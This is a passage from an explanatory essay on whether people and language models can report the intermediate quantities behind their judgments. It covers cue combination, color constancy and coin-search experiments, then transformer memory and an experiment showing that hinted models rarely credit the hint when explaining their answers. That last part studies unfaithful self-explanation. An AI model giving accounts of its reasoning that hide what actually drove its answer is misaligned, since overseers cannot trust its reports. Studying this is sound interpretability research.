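Here $z_t$ and $z_d$ are the values of the property that each cue specifies, and $k_t$ and $k_d$ measure how strongly perception responds to each cue. In the example above, with both strengths set to 1, cues of 30 and 40 give 50 and two cues of 35 give 49.5, so the two surfaces would still be very hard to tell apart. Any rule that turns two numbers into one has this effect, so the argument about lost cues does not depend on which model is right.

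### Finding the odd one out

An observer could keep the separate cues as well as the combined estimate. *Combining sensory information* (Hillis, Ernst and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people do. Each trial had three stimuli. Two were identical and had cues that agreed, and the participant had to pick out the third, which differed, on any basis. In one version, the stimuli were surfaces with texture and disparity cues to slant. In the other, they were bars whose size people could both see and feel.

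The informative trials are those in which the odd stimulus has one cue raised and the other lowered. Someone who can consult the cues separately should notice it, because each cue has changed, but someone who has only the combined estimate has to guess, with a one in three chance of being right, because the changes cancel. When both cues change in the same direction, combining them helps. If the cues are equally reliable, the combined estimate has half the variance, so people should be able to detect a change about 30% smaller than with one cue.

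In both versions, people did better when the cues changed together than with a single cue, so they were combining the cues. When texture and disparity changed in opposite directions, people did worse than with one cue alone. They apparently couldn't ignore the disparity and go by the texture, although that would have helped. This deficit was much smaller with vision and touch. Hillis and colleagues concluded that people lose single-cue information when they combine cues within vision, but not when they combine vision with touch.

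This is stronger evidence than a failure to describe the cues would have been. Participants only had to choose, without describing anything or knowing what disparity is, so a lack of vocabulary can't explain their errors.

The contrast with touch makes sense because texture and disparity at one spot in the visual field nearly always come from the same surface, while a hand may be touching something other than what the eyes are looking at. A person who always combined sight and touch would often mix information about different objects. Landy and colleagues report that people stop combining seen and felt size when the object they see and the object they feel are in different places.

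The loss within vision was only partial, however. Hospedales and Vijayakumar (2009), in *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*, point out that if people had only the average, they should have missed opposite changes to the two cues, however large. People did miss somewhat larger changes than they would have with one cue, but they detected changes larger than that. Hospedales and Vijayakumar think the results show only that people tend to merge cues more strongly within vision than between vision and touch. In their model, the observer also infers whether the cues share a cause, and can identify the odd stimulus when the conflict is large enough. The original researchers thought instead that the texture itself began to look uneven. Under either explanation, people could notice that something was wrong with a surface without knowing the two slants.

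The visual system must also keep track of conflicts for longer. Landy and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wore a lens that magnified the image in one eye horizontally for six days. At first, surfaces squarely facing the wearer seemed slanted by about 10 degrees when seen with both eyes, while surfaces seen by texture with one eye looked normal. The error gradually disappeared, and when the lens came off, slant judged from disparity was wrong in the opposite direction for a few days. The visual system could hardly have corrected disparity without some sign that it was wrong. This need for correction may also explain why the ability to combine cues develops late. Nardini (2010) describes a hypothesis that children benefit from keeping their senses separate because this lets them calibrate one against another while their bodies grow.

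### A room that grows

In the odd-one-out task, the important changes were close to the limit of what people can detect. Rauschecker, Solomon and Glennerster (2006), in *Stereo and Motion Parallax Cues in Human 3D Vision*, used much larger changes and tried to train people to use the cues they seemed to be missing.

Participants wore a headset and walked across a virtual room with brick walls. As they walked, the room could grow or shrink by a factor of up to four. It scaled around the point midway between their eyes, so each brick moved away as it grew, and the change was detectable only by comparing views. People can do this using stereo, the disparity between the two eyes' views, or motion parallax, the greater shift of near objects than far ones when the head moves. They can normally detect a change in disparity of 10 to 20 percent, and in this apparatus they could tell from stereo and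 motion alone when they walked through a virtual wall from a small room into a large one. But when the room grew around them, they saw a stable room.

The participants compared a cube on the left side of the room with one that appeared after they had walked to the right. To match the first cube, they chose a second that was somewhere between the same physical size and the same number of bricks high. Stereo and motion were therefore affecting their answers, although nobody noticed the room change. The researchers modeled perceived size as

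$$S = w_T T + w_P P$$

where $T$ is the size relative to the bricks, $P$ is the size according to stereo and motion parallax, and the weights add up to 1. The weight on the bricks averaged 0.43 for cubes at 0.75 m and 0.56 at 1.5 m.

During training, participants were told after they answered whether they had been right. In the first experiment, the right answer was the size relative to the bricks, and the four participants' squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by a factor of 3.9. In the second experiment, with three participants, the right answer was the physical size, which they could determine only from stereo and motion. Their error fell by a factor of 4.1, so this training seemed at first to work too.

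But the participants had become worse at matching the two cubes when the room stayed the same size and the cubes were at different distances. Their deviation from the correct match was 1.63 times as large as before the feedback. Giving more weight to stereo and motion can't have caused this. In a room that doesn't change, both cues are correct, so $T = P = 1$ and $S = w_T + w_P = 1$ whatever the weights are.

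Rauschecker and colleagues offer two explanations. The feedback may have changed how stereo and motion signals related to perceived size, or the participants may have found a trick. They couldn't see whether the room had grown, but how far away the two cubes seemed was a rough clue, which they could use to adjust their answers. This would help on most trials but hurt when the room hadn't changed. The first explanation fitted the data better for two of the three participants, while the second matches what participants said they were doing. If they were using a trick, they couldn't easily stop, because their errors grew when the feedback ended and the researchers asked them to judge by appearance alone.

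Under both explanations, feedback improved people's answers without giving them access to the quantity behind those answers. One of the three participants in the second experiment was an author who knew exactly which cue to use, but knowing it didn't help. Only five people took part in all, two of them authors, but the odd errors appeared in everyone who received feedback about physical size.

People lost access to only one of the two merged cues. They could still compare a cube with the bricks, so they had access to its size relative to the room and to the combined size, but not to its size from stereo and motion alone. Other tasks and instructions can give people more access than this task did.

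### Does the horizon moon look near or far?

People in these experiments could not report a quantity they had used, and in the moon illusion they may report the opposite of what their visual system registered. The moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky, although it spans about half a degree in both places. The psychologists Lloyd Kaufman and Irvin Rock argued in 1962 that the ground stretching toward the horizon makes the visual system register the moon there as farther away. By the size formula, if the registered distance is 1.5 times as great at the same angle, the moon should look 1.5 times as wide.

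Yet many people say that the large moon on the horizon looks *nearer*. Defenders of the theory reply that the distance people report is not the one their visual system used. On this account, the registered distance makes the moon look large, but people can't report it. When asked how far away the moon seems, they reason that a moon that looks so big must be close. If so, their report misdescribes the process, much like Claude's claim that it carried the 1, because they worked out a sensible answer from how big the moon looks and from general knowledge.

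People mix reasoning into reports of how things look. Durgin, Ruff and Russell (2012), in *Constant Enough*, found that people wearing heavy backpacks judged slopes to be steeper because the experiment seemed to call for that answer, not because of the weight. This makes the two-distance explanation believable, but it isn't evidence that the visual system registers the horizon moon as farther away.

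Such evidence is hard to get. If nobody can report the registered distance, and researchers infer it from how large the moon looks, then no report could count against the theory. The inference also relies on a rule tying perceived size to perceived distance, and Battaglia and colleagues cite a survey that found various failures of that rule. Kaufman and Rock showed that hiding the ground weakens the illusion, but doing so also hides the trees and houses near the moon, and a rival explanation is that the moon looks large because those objects fill such small angles. If that explanation is right, the visual system never computed a greater distance, and people who call the moon near are making a reasonable guess from its size.

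### Judging the lamp

Researchers have tested the same question more directly with light. The light that reaches the eye from a surface, its luminance $L$, is the product of the illumination $E$ and the share $R$ that the surface reflects. White paper that reflects 90 percent of a dim light and black paper that reflects 4.5 percent of a light twenty times as strong have the same luminance. People can nevertheless usually tell white from black. A natural explanation, which goes back to Helmholtz, is that the visual system estimates the illumination and divides it out:

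$$\hat{R} = \frac{L}{\hat{E}}$$

Helmholtz called this "discounting the illuminant". If he was right, people's reports about the light should agree with their reports about the surfaces.

Rutherford and Brainard (2002) tested this with two chambers. People first adjusted the light in one chamber until the illumination looked the same as in the other, then adjusted a test patch in one until it looked as light as a patch in the other. The first match should have made the two values of $\hat{E}$ equal, and the second should have done the same for $\hat{R}$. The patches should therefore have had equal luminance, but their luminances differed. In a second experiment, changing the area right around a patch changed how light the patch looked but not how bright the illumination seemed.

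Color gives a similar result. Granzier, Brenner and Smeets (2009), in *Can illumination estimates provide the basis for color constancy?*, asked people to judge the color of a lamp from the scene it lit. People did this very poorly, but were much better at judging the color of a surface in the scene. If they had worked out the surface color from an estimate of the lamp's color, and could report that estimate, they should have judged the lamp better.

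One could save the theory the way Kaufman and Rock saved theirs, by supposing that the visual system has an accurate estimate of the light that people can't report. This is what limited central access would lead one to expect. Granzier and colleagues draw the simpler conclusion that color constancy relies on relationships that the illumination does not affect. For example, if one surface reflects 80 percent of the light and its neighbor 40 percent, their luminances are in the ratio of two to one under any lamp that lights both equally:

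$$\frac{L_1}{L_2} = \frac{E R_1}{E R_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_2}$$

A visual system that used such ratios would never need to estimate $E$. This would also explain why changing the surround of a patch altered its lightness but not the apparent illumination. People asked about the lamp would have to work out an answer on the spot, and might well do so badly. In that case, their report of the surface would not omit an estimate of the lamp's light, because the visual system would never have made one.

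A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Granzier, Smeets and Brenner (2012) had people match surfaces on backgrounds of different colors. If the visual system reasons about the light, people should have attributed more of the color difference to the lamp when the display simulated a change in illumination more realistically. But the results were very similar to those with a plain display.

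Still, the visual system may represent the illumination in some form. Cohen notes that people can match the illumination of two scenes when experimenters ask them to, and describes another family of models that require the illumination. In these models, the visual system tests whether a change in the light could account for the difference between two signals, and if it could, treats the surfaces as alike. It represents the illumination as $\hat{E}$ but never computes a separate value, $\hat{R}$, for the surface.

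We can't tell from the reports alone which account is right. A person could answer wrongly about the lamp because their estimate of its light was hidden from them or because they made no estimate, and could answer correctly using a calculation that played no part in seeing the surface. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and its answer changed to Sacramento. The equivalent here would be to change only a person's estimate of the light and see whether the paper looked darker. In these experiments psychologists could change only the scene, and a new lamp or surround alters many signals at once.

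## Can people or vision networks recover the cues when asked?

When the visual system merges texture and disparity into one estimate of slant, people can no longer tell the two cues apart if they differ only slightly. Other visual corrections seem to discard less information. If half of a white wall is in sunlight and half is in shadow, most people would say that the paint is the same all over, and also that the shadowed half looks darker. Cohen's *Computation and the Ambiguity of Perception* discusses several cases like this, in which people can answer either way about the same scene. Two telephone poles at different distances look the same size in one sense and different sizes in another, and a tilted penny looks round but also has something in common with an oval.

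Once the percept has formed, a cue may be lost, so that it no longer affects what the person does except through the percept. It may persist and influence some of the person's behavior, although the person can't report it. Or the person may be able to report it when asked the right question.

### Same paint, different light

Cohen describes an experiment by Arend and Reeves (1986) in which changing the instructions changed people's answers. Participants adjusted a colored patch under one light until it matched a patch under another. They changed its color a lot when asked to match hue and saturation, but very little when asked to make it look "cut from the same piece of paper". The size of the adjustment shows how different the patches looked to begin with, so they looked very different in hue and saturation but much the same as pieces of paper.

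The psychologist Irvin Rock distinguished a constancy mode of seeing from a proximal mode, which follows the image in the eye. *‘Seeing’ proximal representations* points out that artists need the proximal mode because a faithful drawing depends on how large things are in the image. Cohen argues that even people who never draw must retain something of the image, because if they had only the corrected color of a half-shaded cup, they couldn't see where the shadow ends.

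According to Cohen, a tilted penny can look both round and oval without contradiction because the two properties have different roles in one computation. The visual system starts from the fact that the penny affects the eye as an oval seen head-on would, and uses this and other information to work out that the penny is round. On this account, people who say that the penny looks oval are reporting an input to the computation of its shape.

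A correct report doesn't prove that the person kept the input, however. If an object's true ratio of height to width is $b$, and someone tilts it backward by an angle $\tau$, the ratio in the image is roughly

$$a = b\cos\tau$$

A round coin ($b = 1$) tilted by 45 degrees has a ratio of about 0.71 in the image, the same as an untilted oval whose true ratio is 0.71. The visual system has to work out the true ratio $b$ from the image ratio $a$ and the tilt $\tau$, but someone who sees the coin as round and tilted by 45 degrees could also work back to $a$. Henke and Weksler (2023), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, describe the philosopher Robert Briscoe's suggestion that people might do this by imagining a flat shape that would exactly cover the coin and describing that shape.

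When experimenters ask for the shape in the image, people tend to choose one that is too close to the object's true shape. They may have kept the cue but have imperfect access to it, or they may be reconstructing it imperfectly. The same doubt arose about a model that correctly names Texas, because it might do so from general knowledge.

### Searching for the oval coin

Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone avoided this problem by not asking about the image. In nine experiments published in 2020, they tested whether a tilted round coin makes an oval one harder for people to find. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Morales explains the reasoning with books. A red book is easy to find among green books but hard to find among orange ones, because red and orange look similar. Likewise, if a tilted round coin still looks oval in some way, it should make a real oval harder to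 find.

In the basic experiment, participants saw an oval coin and a round coin and had to pick the oval one quickly. The round coin either faced the viewer or was tilted so that its outline in the image matched the oval's. People took longer and made more mistakes when the outlines matched. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in five of the experiments.

| Version | Round coin facing the viewer | Round coin tilted |
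|---|---|---|
| Still pictures | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Moving pictures | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Moving pictures, with a delay before answering | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| Real coins | 97.4 | 94.5 |
| Real coins, with head movement | 98.4 | 97.2 |

The figures for pictures leave out participants who scored below 80 percent. With everyone included, the first row would be 87.1 and 83.5.

These percentages come from *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived* (Burge and Burge, 2022), a critique by a vision scientist and a philosopher who argue that the experiments don't show interference of any kind. The outline is enough to distinguish a round coin facing the viewer from the oval, but when the round coin is tilted so that the outlines match, people have to rely on shading, highlights and the coin's visible edge. Burge and Burge consider these cues weaker, and weaker cues tend to make people slower and less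 accurate. On this view, the tilted coin's outline stops being useful but doesn't distract anybody. Better controls could not solve the problem, because without the other cues nobody could tell the two coins apart.

Burge and Burge also found that experiments with larger slowdowns had larger differences in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. Morales and Firestone point out in their reply, *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, that a confusing resemblance would cause errors as well as delays. The correlation therefore fits both explanations. They also argue that a visible edge and different shading should make the tilted coin easier to reject. This is only a partial answer, because tilting the coin adds those differences but removes the difference in outline.

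Their better evidence comes from giving people more time. If the slowdown occurred only because the shape of a tilted coin takes longer to work out, it should disappear given enough time. But it remained when participants had to look at the coins for a second before answering. It also remained with real wooden coins left in front of them for nearly half an hour. All of these participants had first identified every shape correctly without time pressure. Morales and Firestone accept that this doesn't settle the matter, but the objection about weak cues doesn't easily explain it.

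The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, because both allow that people have some awareness of the shape an object has in the image. Burge and Burge accept that people looking at a tilted dinner plate are commonly aware of an elliptical shape. They deny that people *perceive* this shape, because they reserve the word for properties of the object and its position relative to the viewer. In their terms, vision senses the shape in the image, and this affects how people see the plate but is not part of what they see.

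The search times alone don't establish that people have conscious access to the coin's outline. Commenting on Morales, Cohen points out that a reaction time covers every step up to the key press. The slowdown shows only that the mind represents the outline somewhere. The press account, Neuroscience News' *‘Philosophy experiment’ tests our ability to see the world as it is*, went further, reporting that people couldn't help seeing the round coins as ovals.

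Henke and Weksler show how the effect could be unconscious. In many theories of visual search, a fast early stage processes the whole scene at once and picks out likely targets, which the person then checks one by one. If this stage works with outlines, it rejects a round coin that faces the viewer but passes a tilted one. The person then has two coins to check instead of one and takes longer, without noticing any resemblance. This explanation fits less easily with the delay experiment, because the early stage should have finished before anyone could answer. It would fit better if people restart the search when they are allowed to respond.

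Henke and Weksler propose testing coins shown too briefly for people to see them consciously. If tilted coins then did not distract people, that would favor the view that the resemblance is conscious. They also mention preliminary results by Kelly, in which seeing tilted coins did not prime judgments about flat ellipses. So the coin experiments are good evidence that the outline persists, but the evidence that people can report it comes from studies that asked them to.

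### Two circles moving in depth

Paul Linton, a vision researcher at Columbia University, makes the more radical claim that some corrections never change what people see, only how they judge it. His main evidence in *Linton Stereo Illusion* (2024) is a display of two circles, one 50 cm from the viewer and a smaller one in front of it at 40 cm. The back circle moves forward to 40 cm while the front circle moves to either 30 cm or 33.3 cm. The circles stay the same size in the image. Viewers then say in which version the two seem to move together as if rigidly joined.

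Moving the front circle to 30 cm keeps the physical gap at 10 cm. Moving it to 33.3 cm keeps the disparity constant instead. With the eyes a distance $I$ apart, the disparity between a near and a far point is roughly

$$\delta \approx I\left(\frac{1}{D_{\text{near}}} - \frac{1}{D_{\text{far}}}\right)$$

If $I$ is 6.4 cm, the circles start with a disparity of about 1.8 degrees. The disparity stays the same if the front circle moves to 33.3 cm but rises to about 3 degrees if the circle moves to 30 cm. About 90 percent of the conference visitors who tried the display chose the version with constant disparity. In the other version, the gap seemed to stretch as the circles approached. People's answers therefore followed disparity rather than physical distance.

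The usual explanation would be that the visual system does convert disparity into distance, but uses a wrong estimate of how far away the circles are. Linton replies that the best-known model of this kind predicts the opposite distortion at such close range: the gap should seem to shrink.

Another explanation is that the constant image size causes the illusion, since real objects look larger as they approach. Linton agrees that the stretching is no longer apparent when the circles grow realistically. Most researchers would conclude that the visual system has combined two cues into a better percept, but Linton believes that the percept stays the same and only the judgment improves. To support this, Linton added stationary markers at 30 and 50 cm. The moving circles appeared to reach the markers whether or not the circles changed size, which suggests that people saw the same depth in both versions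 without realizing it.

If that is right, people misdescribe what they see, and markers can help them correct the description. Linton (2025), in *Experiential3D*, argues the same about the hollow face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a protruding face. An object placed in the hollow still appears at its correct depth, which would be strange if people saw the face as protruding.

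The illusion is weak evidence that people can recover a cue after correction. It shows what they see when disparity has little competition from other cues, and they no longer notice the stretching once a realistic change of size is added. In the virtual room, the brick walls similarly kept people from noticing that the room was growing. Only the comparison with the markers suggests that disparity remains available after correction, and that comparison is informal. One reviewer did not see the back circle move equally far in both versions. Linton presents the work as a report of an experience, to be followed by controlled experiments.

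### Which cues survive?

Texture and disparity at one spot are still the clearest case of loss. Stereo and motion signals may also have been lost in the growing-room experiment, but it can't rule out that the signals persisted and participants couldn't access them.

The visual system's adjustment to the magnifying lens is better evidence that it can keep information people don't report. The coin search is also evidence of this if Henke and Weksler are right. The paper-matching experiment shows more, because people gave different answers when the instructions asked about color instead of paper.

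The kind of computation may explain much of the difference. Averaging two slants discards their disagreement, but correcting a shape for tilt need not lose any information. As Burge and Burge stress, a percept represents an object's orientation as well as its shape, and a person who has both $b$ and $\tau$ can recover $a$. Similarly, a person who sees how big and how far away a friend is could work out how much of the view the friend fills. This would explain why people can draw in perspective but can't say which slant the texture alone indicated. It also makes it hard to tell whether someone kept a cue or worked it out again.

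### What a network keeps when it ignores position

A network that recognizes a cat anywhere in a picture seems to have discarded the cat's position. But only the label has to stay the same. Suppose the label depends on $u \cdot h$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last activation $h$, and that moving the cat changes this activation by $\Delta h$. The network can ignore the move and still keep the position if

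$$u \cdot \Delta h = 0 \quad \text{but} \quad v \cdot \Delta h \neq 0$$

for some other set of weights $v$. A probe with the weights $v$ would then respond to the position, while the label stayed "cat".

The brain seems to keep information about an object's position, size and pose even as it works out what the object is. These properties don't depend on the kind of object. In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) tested how well simple probes could recover them from neurons at successive stages of the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects. Recovery improved along the pathway, even though neurons near the end are also the best at distinguishing kinds of object. In inferior temporal cortex, a late stage, it matched human performance. An artificial network used as a model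 of the pathway showed the same pattern.

The improvement comes from later layers of a network putting information about position into a form that a simple probe can read. They can't add such information, since they have only the image to work from. The pixels already determine where the cat is, but no fixed weighted sum of pixels gives its position across many different scenes. So when a probe fails on an early layer, the information may still be there. Hong and colleagues measured mostly geometric properties, so their result doesn't show whether such networks also keep information about lighting.

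A network may be unable to report a position even if a probe can read it perfectly from the network's activations. An ordinary recognition network can only output labels, so it cannot state where a cat is in an image. The probe adds a new output connected directly to the activation. In a system that writes explanations, the computation that produces the words would have to receive the position and use it, and a probe doesn't test whether either happens. In Huang and Chang's counting network, some counts that a probe could read did not affect the answer.

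Burge and Burge similarly argue that neural activity can correlate with a property without being a perception of it, and they accuse Morales and colleagues of confusing the two. They note that information about viewpoint persists in higher visual areas, but this alone doesn't establish what people perceive.

A model that accepts a picture and a written question would allow a fairer comparison with people. An experimenter could show it the half-shaded wall and ask whether the two halves have the same paint, then whether they send the same amount of light to the camera. If a probe found the difference in light but the model answered that there was none, the model would have kept the cue without reporting it. A correct answer would be harder to interpret, because the picture is still part of the input while the model writes. The model could work out the difference afresh, much as a person can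 look at the wall again.

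## Does an explanation draw on the computation it describes?

A model explaining its answer can construct a plausible account from the question and the answer, which are still in its input. But it also stores some of its earlier internal results, and the explanation could draw on those instead. For example, if the model represented Texas while producing "Austin", it might use that stored representation when generating the explanation.

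An intervention could test whether an explanation draws on the model's stored state or is a reconstruction. Suppose the model represented Texas at the last word of the prompt, "is", just before it answered. An experimenter could replace that representation with one of California, leave the representation of "Dallas" unchanged, keep "Austin" as the answer and ask for an explanation. An explanation that draws on the stored state should shift toward California, while a reconstruction should still name Texas.

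### What the first pass leaves behind

Later positions in a text get information from earlier ones through attention. At each position, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, from the state it receives. The key affects how much weight a later position gives to this one, and the value is what the later position gets. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

$$k_i = K_\ell\, h_{\ell-1,i}, \qquad v_i = V_\ell\, h_{\ell-1,i}, \qquad a_j = \sum_{i \le j} w_{ji}\, v_i$$

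$h_{\ell-1,i}$ is the state at position $i$ after the previous layer, and $a_j$ is what attention gathers at position $j$. $K_\ell$ and $V_\ell$ are grids of numbers fixed by training. The weight $w_{ji}$ depends on how well the key at $i$ matches the query, a list of numbers that the layer computes at $j$.

The model keeps the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that keys and values do not change as the text grows, because no position can attend to a later one. The keys and values from the pass that produced "Austin" are therefore still available, unchanged, when the model starts its explanation. If the software removes text from the conversation, such as an earlier chain of thought, it also removes the keys and values for that text.

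The order of the layers limits how an explanation can use the stored keys and values. Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues point out in *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) that each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. Information added by layer 20 is therefore first available in the keys and values of layer 21. In a model with 36 layers, later positions can read it only in layers 21 to 36, which leaves few layers to turn it into words. What layer 36 adds is never stored, because no later layer computes keys and values from it. It affects later text only through the token it helps to choose.

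The limit is a design choice, because a model writing one token at a time has already run all its layers on the earlier tokens. Its lower layers just can't use the higher layers' results. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) built a version that merges the states of all layers into one memory that every layer can read. On short programs of 100 statements that repeatedly updated three variables, it scored 99.1 percent, against 33.7 percent for a standard transformer. In the standard transformer, each update moves a variable's value up a layer until no layers are left. Oncescu and colleagues partly lift the restriction by having each layer compute its stored keys and values from its own output. Neither group tested models' explanations of their own computation.

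It is less clear how much the limit matters in ordinary language models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied questions that need two facts in sequence and proposed that models sometimes work out the first fact too late in their layers to look up the second. Copying the state from a later layer back into an earlier one often produced the right answer. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) repeated the copying and found small gains over a control, such as 40.0 percent against 31.2 percent, but the pair of layers that worked best changed from run to run.

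*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives better evidence. The experimenters inserted a representation of the first fact's answer into two Qwen models. Success on the second step rose from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent when they inserted it in early or middle layers, but not when they inserted it in late layers. A quantity can therefore be present in the model but appear too late for a particular use. An explanation may be able to use a representation that appears later, since it probably takes fewer layers to turn a representation of Texas into the word "Texas" than to find the state's capital.

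In perception, merging texture and disparity into one estimate of slant kept people from using the two cues separately to detect small changes. A transformer also merges quantities, and it doesn't store everything that happens inside a layer. But if layer 12 averages two numbers that layer 8 represented separately, the keys and values in layers 9 to 12 can still carry both numbers. Later positions can attend to them if the model has learned to do so in training.

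Stored traces can influence what a model writes later. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept while a model processed the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, and the model's answers still shifted. The disturbance was artificial, so the result does not show that ordinary explanations use ordinary traces.

### The observer test

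The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked the same question about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people usually explain their own behavior by judging which causes are plausible, not by consulting a memory of the process. They considered perception the obvious case, and thought it absurd to ask someone how much they had relied on converging parallel lines to judge depth. But people readily explain why they chose a product or liked a person, and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those explanations come from.

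In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide."

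These studies resemble the hint tests on language models, but Nisbett and Wilson added a comparison with outsiders who knew only the situation. If people explain their judgments by remembering how they reached them, they should be more accurate than the outsiders. If they are applying common ideas about cause and effect, the outsiders should do just as well.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants read the application, rated the applicant on four qualities, and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who didn't read the application, estimated how such facts would influence their own ratings. The researchers then calculated how closely the two groups' average answers correlated with each other and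 with the facts' true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' estimates | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of introspection if an observer can match it. By this standard, Claude's mention of preeclampsia is no evidence of access to its own computation, because a doctor who saw the question and the answer would have guessed the same.

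But a match with observers does not prove that people are guessing. If the real cause of a judgment is also the plausible one, someone who remembers it and someone who guesses will give the same report. The comparison also used group averages, and each correlation seems to rest on only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact. Such a comparison could easily miss individuals who knew what had influenced them.

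Critics also objected to inferring that people are ignorant of a cause because they don't mention it. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, describes the reasoning as "because people fail to identify the variable manipulated", they do not understand what caused their behavior. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. About half of the answers related to the word pairs would have occurred without them, so a student who attributed her answer to her mother's detergent may well have been correct.

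In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller raised a different problem. Some theories held that people change their behavior because they reason about its causes, but participants' reports did not mention such reasoning. If people cannot report these processes, their absence from the reports no longer counts against the theories. The same problem arose with the moon illusion.

Nisbett and Wilson allow that people can report intermediate results. An acquaintance told them he had recalled his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's last name. They reply that he still can't say how he retrieved the uncle's name. But if that name led him to the answer, it was an intermediate quantity, and he reported it. So even if people can't observe their mental processes, a model might still be able to report a result such as Texas.

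### A hint with a known effect

In September 2026 Eftekharizadeh added a hint to prompts, confirmed that it changed models' answers, and then looked for its influence in the computation that produced their explanations. The prompts were 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, and the hint said that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was a certain option, which was always wrong. Each model answered with and without the hint. A further prompt then presented the hinted option as the model's answer and asked why the model had chosen that option.

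| Model | Rise in choosing the hinted option (percentage points) | Explanations that credited the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37 |

The hint thus strongly affected the first three models, and in three of the four models at most 1.8 percent of explanations credited it. Eftekharizadeh read every apparent mention and searched widely for missed ones, finding only 8 in 8,464 explanations. In 7 of these, a 48-token limit cut the explanation off just before it named the expert, so longer explanations might credit the hint more often.

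The prompt assigned the hinted answer to the model even when it had originally resisted the hint. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 16.7 percent of those cases, but in only 3.1 percent of the cases where it had followed the hint. Its overall rate of 6.4 percent therefore overstates how often it mentioned the hint for answers it had actually chosen.

### Looking for the hint inside the explanation

Eftekharizadeh first used attribution to rank the parts of the model by their contribution to the hint's effect. While Qwen3-1.7B was answering, the top 24 of 476 parts recovered 91 percent of the effect of a different kind of hint, 2.85 times as much as random sets of similar parts. While the model was explaining, the top parts did 2.42 times as well as random ones. The control used new questions and compared the top parts with random parts of the same type from the same layers, to rule out parts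 that matter for any fluent text. The ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2, and the effect was too small relative to its variation to support a conclusion.

The next test moved internal states from the answering pass into the explanation pass. To measure the result, let $p$ be the probabilities for the first word of the explanation, $p'$ the probabilities when the hint names a different wrong option, and $p^*$ the probabilities with the original hint after an internal edit. The score is

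$$\Delta = \frac{(p^* - p)\cdot u}{(p' - p)\cdot u}, \qquad u = \log p' - \log p$$

A score of 1 means the edit moved the explanation as far as changing the hint itself would. The answer being explained stays fixed.

Transplanted states gave a score of 0.194, but states from a run whose hint named the other option gave 0.189, so the first score is little evidence that the explanation uses what the answering pass computed about the hint. The general part of the effect is the average of the two scores, about 0.19, and the part that depends on which option the hint named is half their difference, about −0.003. Almost all of the effect came from misalignment, because the transplant put states from the hint's words onto other words. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length, the two scores differed by 0.0017, with a margin of error that included zero. This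 doesn't rule out a real effect about 2 percent the size of the natural one.

The main test was whether the model represents the hinted option at the position where it gives its answer. Editing the activations there changes what the model can read through attention when it later writes its explanation, as in the imagined experiment with California. Eftekharizadeh compared states from pairs of prompts that differed only in which option the hint named, and used the differences to estimate a direction in the activations for each change of option, such as from B to D. On questions not used in the fitting, these directions accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variation between the paired states in the first three models, so information about the hinted option was clearly present at that position.

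To test whether the explanation used it, Eftekharizadeh either erased the part of the state along the direction or replaced it with the value from the run with the other hint. Eftekharizadeh also made the same edits along two control directions. One was random but matched the general variation of the model's states, and the other was fitted by the same procedure but with scrambled labels for the hinted options.

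In Qwen3-1.7B, the real direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacement had a detectable effect, but it was about 0.01 percent of the effect of changing the hint itself. The strongest result came from Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction gave a score of 0.0028 and beat the random direction in all three runs. But this result failed the test, which required confidence that directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced less than half of the effect. They reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it.

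### Why did scrambled labels work so well?

A likely reason for this result is how the procedure builds the directions. Scrambling changes the labels but not the measured differences between states. The resulting direction from B to D therefore mixes differences that are not specific to B and D but all come from changing the hint. Erasing it can disturb the explanation much as erasing the real direction does, whereas a random direction need not point near those differences. The size of the edit does not explain the result, because erasing the real and scrambled directions changed the state by similar amounts.

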